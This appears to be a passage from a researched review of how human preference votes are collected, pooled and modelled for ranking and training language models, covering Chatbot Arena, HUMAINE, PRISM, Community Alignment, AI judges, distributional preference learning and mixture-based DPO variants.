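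Fragility of this kind and disagreement among raters can occur separately. Suppose 10,000 raters each vote once, and 60% always choose A while 40% always choose B. The two groups disagree completely, but putting B ahead would require deleting more than 2,000 votes for A. If every rater instead finds the two models equally good and the votes happen to split 5,001 to 4,999 in A's favor, deleting three votes for A is enough.

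Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other data, including sports results, which involve no raters:

| Data | Who judged | Deletions that change the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Website users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Nobody | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| WebDev Arena | Website users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
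| Search Arena | Website users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Men's tennis | Nobody | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Basketball rankings are almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, and rankings built from an AI judge's votes are fragile too. A ranking's fragility depends most on how far the leader is ahead. When Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed GPT-4 version from the Arena data, they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, they had to delete 63.

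They suggest that MT-bench, which has 80 fixed questions, is more robust because it uses experts and carefully written prompts. The number of competitors may also matter. MT-bench has six models, so each takes part in a third of the comparisons. In an arena with 50 models, each takes part in only 4%, so changing a model's score by the same amount requires deleting a much smaller share of the data. The tennis data, which cover at most ten players, are also robust.

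These deletions are the worst possible ones. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials on the Arena data and in all 100 on every other data set.

The two influential votes may have been careless clicks or sincere minority preferences. In one, a student asked for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred a list of chatbots and recommendation systems to a list of compilers and memory allocators. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it predicted that a typical user would notice that only the list of compilers and memory allocators kept to C++. The student may have wanted something else, and one vote isn't enough to tell whether the choice was careless or sincere.

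### Voters bring their own prompts

The largest obstacle to analyzing all these logs is that Arena's users write the prompts they judge. Suppose programmers ask only about code and novelists ask only about fiction. In one population, programmers prefer model A for every task and novelists prefer model B for every task. In another, everyone prefers A for code and B for fiction. Both populations produce the same logs, in which A wins the votes on code and B wins the votes on fiction. But a novelist who starts to program should switch to A only in the second population.

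Language creates the same problem. If one model writes poor Thai, Thai speakers will mark it down, and so would anyone else who could read the answers. A separate Thai ranking would then be useful, but it wouldn't show that Thai speakers have different tastes. Comparing how the same bilingual people vote in each language could separate the two explanations, but votes in the 2025 log can't be linked by voter.

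Rankings differ greatly between tasks. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts of the same 2025 release into 53 categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI, so developers' questions weigh heavily in the global ranking. The correlation between a category's ranking and the overall one ranged from 0.60 for data processing to above 0.93 for topics such as home maintenance. Three of the eight Claude models were in the top five for data processing, though none was in the overall top 20.

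Some of these contrasts are too large to be noise. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in maths, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Its win rate in maths was more than 8 standard errors above its win rate elsewhere, a gap too large to arise by chance even in a search through every model and category. The votes don't show whether people who ask maths questions have unusual tastes or the model is good at maths. The second explanation is more natural, and Jung and colleagues also ranked the model fourth for the accuracy of its maths answers.

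Maths is also one of the few topics where rater error can be detected, because whether an answer is right doesn't depend on the rater's preferences. Jung and colleagues asked two AI models to mark the answers and kept the 2,143 battles on which the markers agreed. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and users chose the right one 74% of the time. Most of the other votes in these battles probably reflect mistakes, or a clearer explanation of a wrong result, rather than a legitimate difference in what people want. Votes on greetings similarly show arbitrary choices. The log has more than 1,000 prompts such as "hi there", and users picked a winner in 79% of them even though the two replies were often nearly the same.

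When both maths answers were right, users still chose a winner 56% of the time. About half of the winning answers stood out for being concise, and about half for giving extra explanation. Some people may like short answers and others long ones, or, equally possibly, everyone may want a short answer to a simple sum and a longer one to a proof.

Political questions should be a good place to find real disagreement among voters. In 81 battles about political or historical disputes, one answer took a side, the other presented several views, and the user chose a winner. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time (95% interval: 44% to 65%). Voters may have been split between people who want a clear position and people who want balance, or most of them may have cared little about the difference. With only one vote per prompt, the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

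To separate differences in raters' tastes from differences in their prompts, several people would have to judge the same answers to the same prompt, or one person would have to judge prompts that other people wrote. Arena's users sometimes send the same prompt, but their votes are spread over many pairs of models. The question of how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" appears 205 times in the 2025 log, with small changes in wording. The log's 53 models form 1,378 pairs, so even this question has fewer than one vote for every six pairs.

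## Evaluations that record who voted

Unlike Arena's 2025 log, evaluations with recruited raters can record each rater's group and link several votes to one person. Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE that compares groups of raters on a large scale.

### Conversations and strata in HUMAINE

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe the leaderboard in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to compare 28 models. Participants choose a topic and send each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns (the median is six), they name a winner or declare a tie on reasoning, communication style, adaptiveness and trust, as well as overall.

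The researchers sampled from 22 strata, each defined by country and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation. The strata overlap, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 belongs to three. Each stratum contains 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons. Within each stratum, an algorithm selected pairs of models more often when the outcome was hard to predict.

The participants made 119,890 judgements, five per comparison, which gives about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per person. HUMAINE can therefore show how groups differ, but it provides very little evidence on whether a given person would vote the same way again.

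### A shared score with adjustments for groups

The statistical model gives each AI model $i$ a shared score $\theta_i$ and an adjustment $u_i$ for each demographic group. For a particular rater, the advantage of A over B is

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 3}\,(d_A - d_B), \qquad d_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}$$

The factor $1/\sqrt3$ keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as a single one. A tie parameter $\nu$ then gives the probabilities

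$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

Suppose A and B have equal shared scores, but the adjustments for people aged 18 to 34 are +0.2 for A and −0.1 for B. If the other adjustments are zero, $\eta$ is 0.17, and A wins 59% of this group's decisive votes.

Separate estimates of every adjustment would be very noisy, so the model uses partial pooling. It treats the adjustments on each axis as draws from a distribution centred on zero and estimates the width of that distribution from the votes. When the groups on an axis seem to differ little, the model pulls all their adjustments towards zero. The prior also favours small differences. At its average width, a voter's age group typically changes the win rate between two equal models by about 3 percentage points.

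For the overall ranking, Petrova and colleagues average the adjustments using census weights, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Because the effects are additive, the calculation requires only each group's share on each axis, not the share of every combination. A model's published score is its expected number of points from playing each of the 27 other models once, with 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Dividing this score by 27 gives a Borda score based on fitted win rates.

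### A clear winner and shifting ranks

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% posterior probability of being the best model. A version of DeepSeek V3 came second, followed by Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3, whose intervals overlap closely. The 95.6% measures certainty about the population average, not the share of people who prefer Gemini.

Petrova and colleagues measure disagreement as the average number of places between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank. This was 2.8 places when people were grouped by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity. Among people aged 18 to 34, Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, while Gemini ranked first in both countries.

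Older participants also declared ties for the overall winner more often, in 12.5% of comparisons against 9.7% among the youngest. The tie rate varied much more between questions than between age groups. On trust, ethics and safety, participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons, perhaps because an ordinary chat about cooking or sport rarely tests those qualities.

Rankings differed between questions too. Grok 3 was second for reasoning but eighth for communication style. People who agree on every specific question could therefore still choose different overall winners if some care more about reasoning and others about style.

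### What a shift of 2.8 places means

How much a shift in rank matters depends on how close the scores are. If neighbouring models are 5 Elo points apart, a model can move 2.8 places by gaining 14 points, which raises its win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 52%. If they are 30 points apart, it needs 84 points, which raises that win rate to 62%. Someone choosing a chatbot for older users would learn more from its win rates in that group than from its rank.

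Noise also changes models' ranks. A stratum with about 2,200 comparisons has about 160 per model, so without pooling, a model's score in that stratum would have a standard error of about 27 Elo points. If the scores were spread as widely as in the 2025 Arena log, errors of this size alone would move a model by roughly two to three places on average.

Partial pooling should reduce this effect. The results for ethnicity and politics suggest that it does, because ranks shifted by only 1.3 to 1.5 places on those axes, even though their strata are about as large as those for age. But they are an imperfect control, because the statistical model pools less on an axis where groups seem to differ more, which leaves more noise in the age results. Shuffling the age labels among participants and refitting the model would show how large a shift to expect from noise. Magistral ranked lower among older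 people in both countries, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although Petrova and colleagues chose it from 28 models as an illustration.

As on Arena, a difference between groups might come from what people ask about rather than from their tastes. Participants chose their own topics, most often health (12.9% of conversations), followed by sports, technology and cooking. Petrova and colleagues used an AI model to label the topics, but the ranking model doesn't include these labels. Comparing age groups within each topic would be a useful check.

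The additive formula also cannot represent some patterns of disagreement. Suppose young Democrats and older Republicans choose A over B 60% of the time, while young Republicans and older Democrats choose B 60% of the time. If the four groups are equally large, each age group and each party splits 50–50. All the adjustments are then zero, and the disagreement does not appear in the model.

Petrova and colleagues tested for such interactions only in tie rates. Depending on the country and the pair of traits, interactions accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation in tie rates between combined groups. Much of this may be noise. The largest US interaction was 2.0 percentage points, while a US group of the minimum size, 170 observations, has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The largest UK interaction was 8.5 points, but one UK group had only 26 observations and a standard error of about 6 points.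 More importantly, tie rates don't measure which model people prefer, so the four groups in the example could all have the same tie rate.

Finally, group averages may leave out most of the disagreement. Suppose younger people choose A over B 55% of the time and older people 45%, and the two groups are equally large. The Elo gap between A and B then differs by 70 points across the two groups, easily enough to change several ranks. Yet age explains only 1% of the variance in votes (0.05² divided by 0.5²). The rest could be noise or come from individuals with firm but different preferences. HUMAINE's model has no term for the individual, and a latent-class model would need several votes from each person to find groups that cut across age, ethnicity and politics.

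### Data with several votes per person

PRISM and Community Alignment, two data sets for training chatbots, do link several votes to each person.

| Data set | People | Comparisons per person | Do several people judge the same answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | about 1 | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 (median) | No |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 (median) | Yes, for 2,582 prompts |

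*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers participants born in 75 countries, who described their values and background, then wrote prompts and rated up to four models' answers on a hidden scale from 1 to 100. Model ranks changed by region. Llama 7B fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people are so noisy that any of the top ten models has a similar chance of doing best. Rank changes in regions with few participants could therefore be mostly noise.

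PRISM confirms that groups choose different topics, with older participants asking more about elections and travel. After adjusting for the type of conversation participants had chosen, 11% of the estimated links between traits and topics were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Preferences still varied when the topic was the same. Seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists, and their ratings differed, although they were rating newly generated answers.

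In the US sample, no model would be a participant's favourite more than 45% of the time when shown with three others chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. That may be true, but the 45% figure is ambiguous in the same way as the earlier 60% figure. It would also arise if everyone shared one scale and the best model scored 156 Elo points above three equal rivals.

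*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset created at Meta. Raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four answers to each prompt. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so differences in the prompts or answers can't explain their disagreements. Linking each person's choices across prompts can show whether, for instance, someone who prefers religious advice on one prompt also prefers it on others.

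The choice of answers matters as much as the choice of raters. If someone writes about a bereavement, some readers would prefer a reply that draws on faith and others a secular one, but votes can't reveal this if every reply is secular. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when 21 models each produced four independent answers to everyday prompts, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Community Alignment uses this method for three of the four opening answers. HUMAINE tests models as they normally behave, which suits a leaderboard, but raters may appear to agree only because the models are alike.

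In a separate survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the same countries to choose among prepared answers. They scored each person on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. In every country, scores varied widely around a single peak near the middle.

Some of this spread must be noise. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, and 70% of the prompts concerned the two scales, so each score averages about seven choices if those prompts were split equally between the scales. If everyone picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular answers, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, the scores would still have a standard deviation of 0.15, and about a third of people would score below 0.35 or above 0.65. Comparing two halves of each person's choices would show how much of the spread is stable. The same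 noise makes it harder to interpret the paper's finding that models' English answers match only 41% of people's scores, because each model's score averages many more answers and so varies less.

### How much recorded traits explain

The rank shifts in HUMAINE and PRISM don't show how much of the disagreement the recorded traits explain. The closest figures come from other kinds of questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that in the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. If votes on chatbots are similar, most disagreement is between people in the same demographic group. When AI models simulated the respondents, political views seemed to explain 60% to 69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. Filling gaps in a rater sample with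 simulated people would therefore greatly exaggerate the differences between groups.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. All the recorded demographic groups were about equally likely to choose actions that showed a given trait. This is only weak evidence that the groups agree, because groups with the same average could still disagree about individual scenarios.

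*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, tested whether tailoring a chatbot to the individual helps. After almost two years, 530 participants returned to compare four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified Llama model. Another was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third was also trained to adapt to each participant's own earlier ratings. The fourth received a description of the participant in its instructions.

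| Version | Chosen as the best first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained to adapt to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Unmodified | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% |

Adapting to each individual improved results only slightly over training on pooled ratings, and the difference was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. People may have similar tastes in chatbot answers, or a few dozen old ratings of similar answers may reveal too little about each person's tastes. The poor result for descriptions is also ambiguous, because the version that used them gave shorter answers and participants preferred longer ones.

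Participants were not very consistent even within one session. They rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods gave the same favourite in only 68.8% of cases. Agreement might be higher if the same question were asked twice, or lower if the two answers were given a few weeks apart.

### Judges with different sensitivities

Raters can differ in how reliably they vote as well as in what they like. A common way to model reliability gives each judge $k$ a sensitivity $\gamma_k$, which multiplies every score gap:

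$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)\big)$$

If a judge with $\gamma = 1$ prefers A in 60% of votes, one with $\gamma = 2$ does so in 69% and one with $\gamma = 0.5$ in 55%. A judge with $\gamma = 0$ votes at random. All judges share the same scores $s$, so they differ only in how reliably their votes follow one common order.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply this model to AI judges in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. They prove that votes labelled by judge identify all the scores and sensitivities, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale, unless the language models are all equally good. The fit gives more weight to sensitive judges, because their votes carry more information about the scores.

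In simulations with 10 to 100 models and 5 to 20 judges, the new model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. Intervals from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit did so less often, and their coverage fell as votes accumulated, because ignoring the judges' unequal sensitivity biases the scores and more votes narrow the intervals around the wrong values. The simulated judges followed the new model exactly, so the result doesn't show how well its intervals work for real judges.

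On real judgements, Xu and colleagues combined six weaker AI judges with two stronger ones. Allowing for each judge's sensitivity raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference came from fitting the same kind of model to a larger set of judgements, so the comparison favours that model. Moonshot AI made the two judges with the highest sensitivities, 3.5 and 2.9. They may be good judges, or they may just have similar preferences. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't allow for biases shared by similar judges.

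A comparison with human votes is more convincing. Ten AI judges assessed answers from 20 models in Chatbot Arena data. The rank correlation with the ranking from human votes was 0.970 for the ordinary fit and 0.995 for the fit with sensitivities. Three swaps of neighbouring models would produce the higher figure. But the human ranking is also pooled, so this shows that weighting the judges helps to recover the average human order, not that it preserves minority tastes.

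Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a similar model in *Who can we trust?*, using eight small language models as judges. The judges compared every pair of 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles and gave a probability for each choice. The average rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 when all judges counted equally and 0.505 when the model estimated their reliability. The best single judge reached 0.504.

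The estimated reliability of these judges correlated at 0.90 with how rarely their choices formed cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), but only at 0.72 with how well they matched human scores. A judge can avoid cycles without assessing quality, for example by always preferring the longer summary. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without correct answers for comparison, nobody can tell "a consistent biased majority from a correct minority".

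### When a minority taste looks like error

Suppose six judges each prefer A to B in 80% of their votes and four each prefer B in 80% of theirs. All ten are equally decisive, but the model uses the same score gap between A and B for every judge, and sensitivities can't be negative. The best fit gives A the higher score, which matches the six judges exactly, and sets the sensitivity of the other four to zero, as if they voted at random. Qian and colleagues say their method can give more weight to a consistent minority, but it can't do so when the minority's order is the reverse of everyone else's.

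If the model allowed negative sensitivities, it would fit all ten judges perfectly. But reversing the sign of every score and every sensitivity leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the votes can't show which camp is right. Requiring sensitivities to be positive lets the majority define what counts as reliable.

The same thing happens when judges disagree about only one pair. Suppose most judges give A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and −1, while a small minority swaps the scores of A and B. Both groups are equally decisive, but if the majority's sensitivity is 1, the model estimates the minority's at about 0.43.

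| Pair | Majority's votes | Minority's votes | Fitted rate for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 27% | 60% |
| A over C | 88% | 73% | 70% |
| B over C | 73% | 88% | 60% |

In the model, the minority are noisy judges who lean towards A, but they actually prefer B. Giving their votes less weight then moves the pooled ranking further from what they want.

With enough votes from each judge, an analyst can detect this mistake. The minority chooses B over A far more often than the fit predicts, which suggests fitting separate scores for these judges, as a latent-class model does. A second vote from each judge on the same pair can also reveal the mistake. If these judges were as noisy as the model implies, their two votes on A and B would agree 52% of the time, but the true rate is 61%.

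The purpose of the ranking determines whether a minority taste should count. When an AI judge stands in for human raters, its preference for long answers is an error if those people don't share it. When a HUMAINE participant prefers long answers, that preference is part of what the leaderboard is meant to measure. An AI stand-in may also match the raters' average scores without predicting individual preferences well. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o simulated each participant and ranked the same conversations. The overall model scores correlated at 0.99 with those from the real participants, but GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

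In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend checking human raters' reliability by repeating questions after a delay, changing the wording and varying the order of the answers. These checks compare people with themselves rather than with the crowd, so they don't penalise someone for having an unusual taste. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts, but it wouldn't usually move the average so far.

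Raters who vote consistently may still be answering different questions. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every repeat test while disagreeing about most answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this kind of disagreement calls for a clearer question, whereas a real difference in values might justify giving the two people different models.

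## Experiments with reward models trained on mixed raters

Developers have to find out that two people want different things before they can give them different models. A reward model trained on pooled votes does not reveal this, because its function $r(x, y)$ has no input for the rater. Since 2023, researchers have tried several solutions, mostly on data where the source of the disagreement was known in advance.

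### Two instructions in one data set

In an early experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a set of votes published by the AI company Anthropic in 2022. Each vote compares two answers at the end of a conversation with a chatbot. Raters were instructed to choose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons, and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the votes, without an input showing which instruction the raters had been given.

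They then scored pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One example is a request for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Each pair has one safe answer and one that complies with the prompt.

| Votes used for training | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with held-out votes on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
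| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model did worse on both goals. It scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the pairs, and its accuracy in predicting helpfulness votes was 4.4 points lower than that of the model trained only on those votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues expect a chatbot trained on the pooled model's scores to give the harmful answers, but they did not train one in this test.

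### A distribution of scores for each answer

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces an answer's single score with a distribution of scores. In the simpler version, the network returns an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and the scores follow a normal curve. A vote compares one random draw from each answer's distribution, so

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

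where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The loss for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer wins. A large $\sigma$ pulls all of an answer's predicted win rates towards 50%. In the categorical version, the network gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so the distribution can have two peaks. More votes would not shrink the spread to zero, because it represents variation that the prompt and answer don't explain.

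The method worked as intended in a small simulation. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone, while an option above 0.8 is worth twice its number to half of the raters and nothing to the rest. Every option's average value is therefore its own number, so 0.9 should rank above 0.7. But 0.7 has a Borda score of 0.80, while 0.9 has a score of 0.50, the same as 0.4. An ordinary fit followed the Borda order closely. The distributional fit gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread, so an analyst would know not to trust their low scores.

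For a whole data set, Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the result as the share of the variance in scores that the answers themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

| Votes used for training | $r^2$, normal version | $r^2$, categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

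Mixing the two kinds of votes lowered $r^2$ in both versions, although neither had access to the instruction.

The spread also makes it possible to rank answers cautiously, by a low percentile of their scores instead of the average. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the 1st percentile is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, because it is helpful but dangerous, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but it ranks below the refusal at the 1st percentile, where it scores −1.33 and the refusal scores −0.20.

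With the cautious reading, the categorical version scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary pooled model. The distributional models were no improvement when answers were ranked by average score. The harmful answer then scored higher in 32.1% of pairs with the categorical version and 30.5% with the normal version. The cautious reading lowered the normal version's rate to 20.3%. Both cautious readings matched about 66% of the votes on helpfulness, 2 percentage points fewer than the ordinary pooled model.

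The two "groups" in this experiment are two instructions given to raters, not two kinds of people. The experiment used test prompts on which the instructions conflict. HH-RLHF records which instruction applied, so a developer could train a separate model for each and combine them. Distributional learning is meant for data without such a record, for example when raters interpret the same instruction differently.

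### What an estimated spread means

The two columns of $r^2$ values differ a great deal, although they come from the same votes. For the votes on helpfulness, hidden influences account for 11% of the variance in the normal version and 37% in the categorical one. The $r^2$ for harmlessness alone in the categorical version is 0.53, the same as for the mixture in the normal version. An analyst therefore can't tell from a single $r^2$ value whether a data set mixes groups. A fall in $r^2$ from one data set to another is more informative, provided the analyst uses the same version for both.

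The formula for $r^2$ has a further weakness when the answers belong to different prompts. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes none of the predicted votes, but it can change $\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$ and therefore $r^2$.

The most serious objection is to the assumption that a rater's scores for the two answers in a vote are independent. Suppose two long answers have average scores of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 2 across raters. People who like detail tend to value both, so the scores have a correlation of 0.75. The standard deviation of the difference is then 1.41, and the first answer wins 76% of votes. Independent scores with standard deviations of 1 would give the same win rate, so assuming independence can make the estimated standard deviations half their true size. Votes on more pairs don't solve this problem.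 Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations always fit the votes.

A wide spread can have causes other than disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues count a rater's random errors among the hidden influences, so $\sigma$ is large both for an answer that everyone finds hard to judge and for one that divides people into firm camps.

The method can still find answers whose win rates vary unusually little with the strength of their rivals. An answer deserves attention if it beats weak rivals only 60% of the time and loses to strong ones only 60% of the time, while others of similar average quality win or lose 90% of such votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read such answers themselves. Developers could also collect more votes on them. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions with 512 anonymous votes each,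 then added up to 64 pairs of repeated votes and up to 64 votes with an option to abstain. With both additions, a simple rule was enough to decide reliably whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the answer or ask the user for more information.

### Sorting raters by all of their votes

Other methods fit several models and try to match each one to a group of raters. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, adapt the EM algorithm from latent-class analysis to DPO, replacing each class's list of scores with a language model. As before, the algorithm uses all of a rater's votes to estimate the probability that the rater belongs to each type. It then trains every type's model on everyone's votes, weighted by these probabilities, and repeats both steps.

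Most of the information about a rater's type comes from knowing which votes the same rater cast. Suppose there are two equally common types, and on every pair each type chooses its own favourite 70% of the time, with the two types favouring opposite options. One vote raises the probability of the better-fitting type from 50% to 70%. If a rater casts ten votes and seven match one type's favourites, the probability of that type rises to 97%.

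The method assumes that a rater's type is unrelated to the prompts they see. This is reasonable when a company assigns prompts at random, but not on Arena or in PRISM, where people write their own. There, the algorithm could sort people by what they ask about.

For users of unknown type, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the models into a single compromise model. A type's regret is the reward it loses by using the compromise instead of its own model, and the compromise is trained to minimize the largest regret of any type. In the earlier example of college advice, including information about the Pell Grant lowers high-income students' reward by 1 unit, while leaving it out lowers low-income students' reward by 20, so this rule would include it. Comparing regrets this way assumes that the estimated rewards of different types are on the same scale.

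Chidambaram and colleagues report that training on choices among three answers worked better than training on pairs, in line with their proof that one pairwise vote per person doesn't identify the rater types. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) presents a related method that doesn't use fixed types. One network condenses several votes by the same rater into a hidden code, which the reward model uses as an extra input. A new user must supply some votes before either method can adapt to that person.

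### Sorting votes one at a time

If the data don't show which votes came from the same rater, a mixture model can group only votes, not raters. In *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025) tested such a mixture by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. The experiment had no human raters. Instead, three reward functions labelled the training comparisons, one for positive sentiment, one for informativeness and one for grammar. The mixture had three output layers, or heads, on one shared network, and the algorithm estimated how much weight to give each head for each vote.

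| Model | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Three heads, learned weights | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Three heads, equal weights | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Three separate networks | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 |

The mixture did better than ordinary DPO on two goals and worse on the third. Most of the improvement remained when the experimenters fixed the heads' weights at one third each, so learning them added little. The heads' average responsibilities for the matching kinds of votes were 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, all close to one third, although Bohne and colleagues describe the heads as specialised. One vote contains too little information to show which of three similar heads it suits.

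In a second experiment, the weights depended on the prompt, which was for either a film review or a book review. Sentiment scores rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. These gains show that a model can benefit from treating different tasks differently, but the experiment doesn't test whether the method can separate people who want different things from the same prompt.

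### Varying the strength of preferences

Despite its similar name, the method of Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, does not fit several models. DPO multiplies the score gap between two answers by a constant $\beta$, and MixDPO replaces this constant with a random variable:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \mathrm{E}_\beta\big[\sigma(\beta\,(r_a - r_b))\big]$$

Training jointly estimates the language model and the distribution of $\beta$, which is either log-normal or gamma. The aim is to stop weak but common preferences from outweighing strong but rare ones. *The Sign Estimator* similarly criticizes standard pooling for giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

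Since $\beta$ is always positive, raters in this model can differ in how firmly they prefer the better answer but not in which answer they prefer. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Training also doesn't use information about which votes came from the same rater, so the formula only changes the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 for half of the votes and 2 for the other half. Across a score gap of 2, the better answer wins 86% of votes, compared with 92% if $\beta$ is always 1.25, the average. Identical raters whose noise followed the flatter curve would produce the same votes.

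The experiments used two small language models and the data sets PRISM, HH-RLHF, and the English part of Community Alignment. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers to 425 test prompts per data set with the answers the same model gave before preference training. The table gives the trained models' win rates, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from DPO.

| Data | Language model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
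|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6%* | 62.3%* |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6%* |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2%* |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9%* |

The paper's abstract cites an 11.2-point gain for Pythia on PRISM, one of the two largest gains. Of the twelve comparisons with DPO, three show significant gains, all with Pythia, and two show significant losses. On Community Alignment, the improved Pythia model still won fewer than half of its comparisons with the model it started from, so the gain there only reduced the damage done by preference training.

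DPO used $\beta = 0.1$ throughout, while MixDPO could change both the average and the spread of $\beta$. Tuning DPO's $\beta$ separately for each data set would show how much of MixDPO's gain depends on variation in $\beta$.

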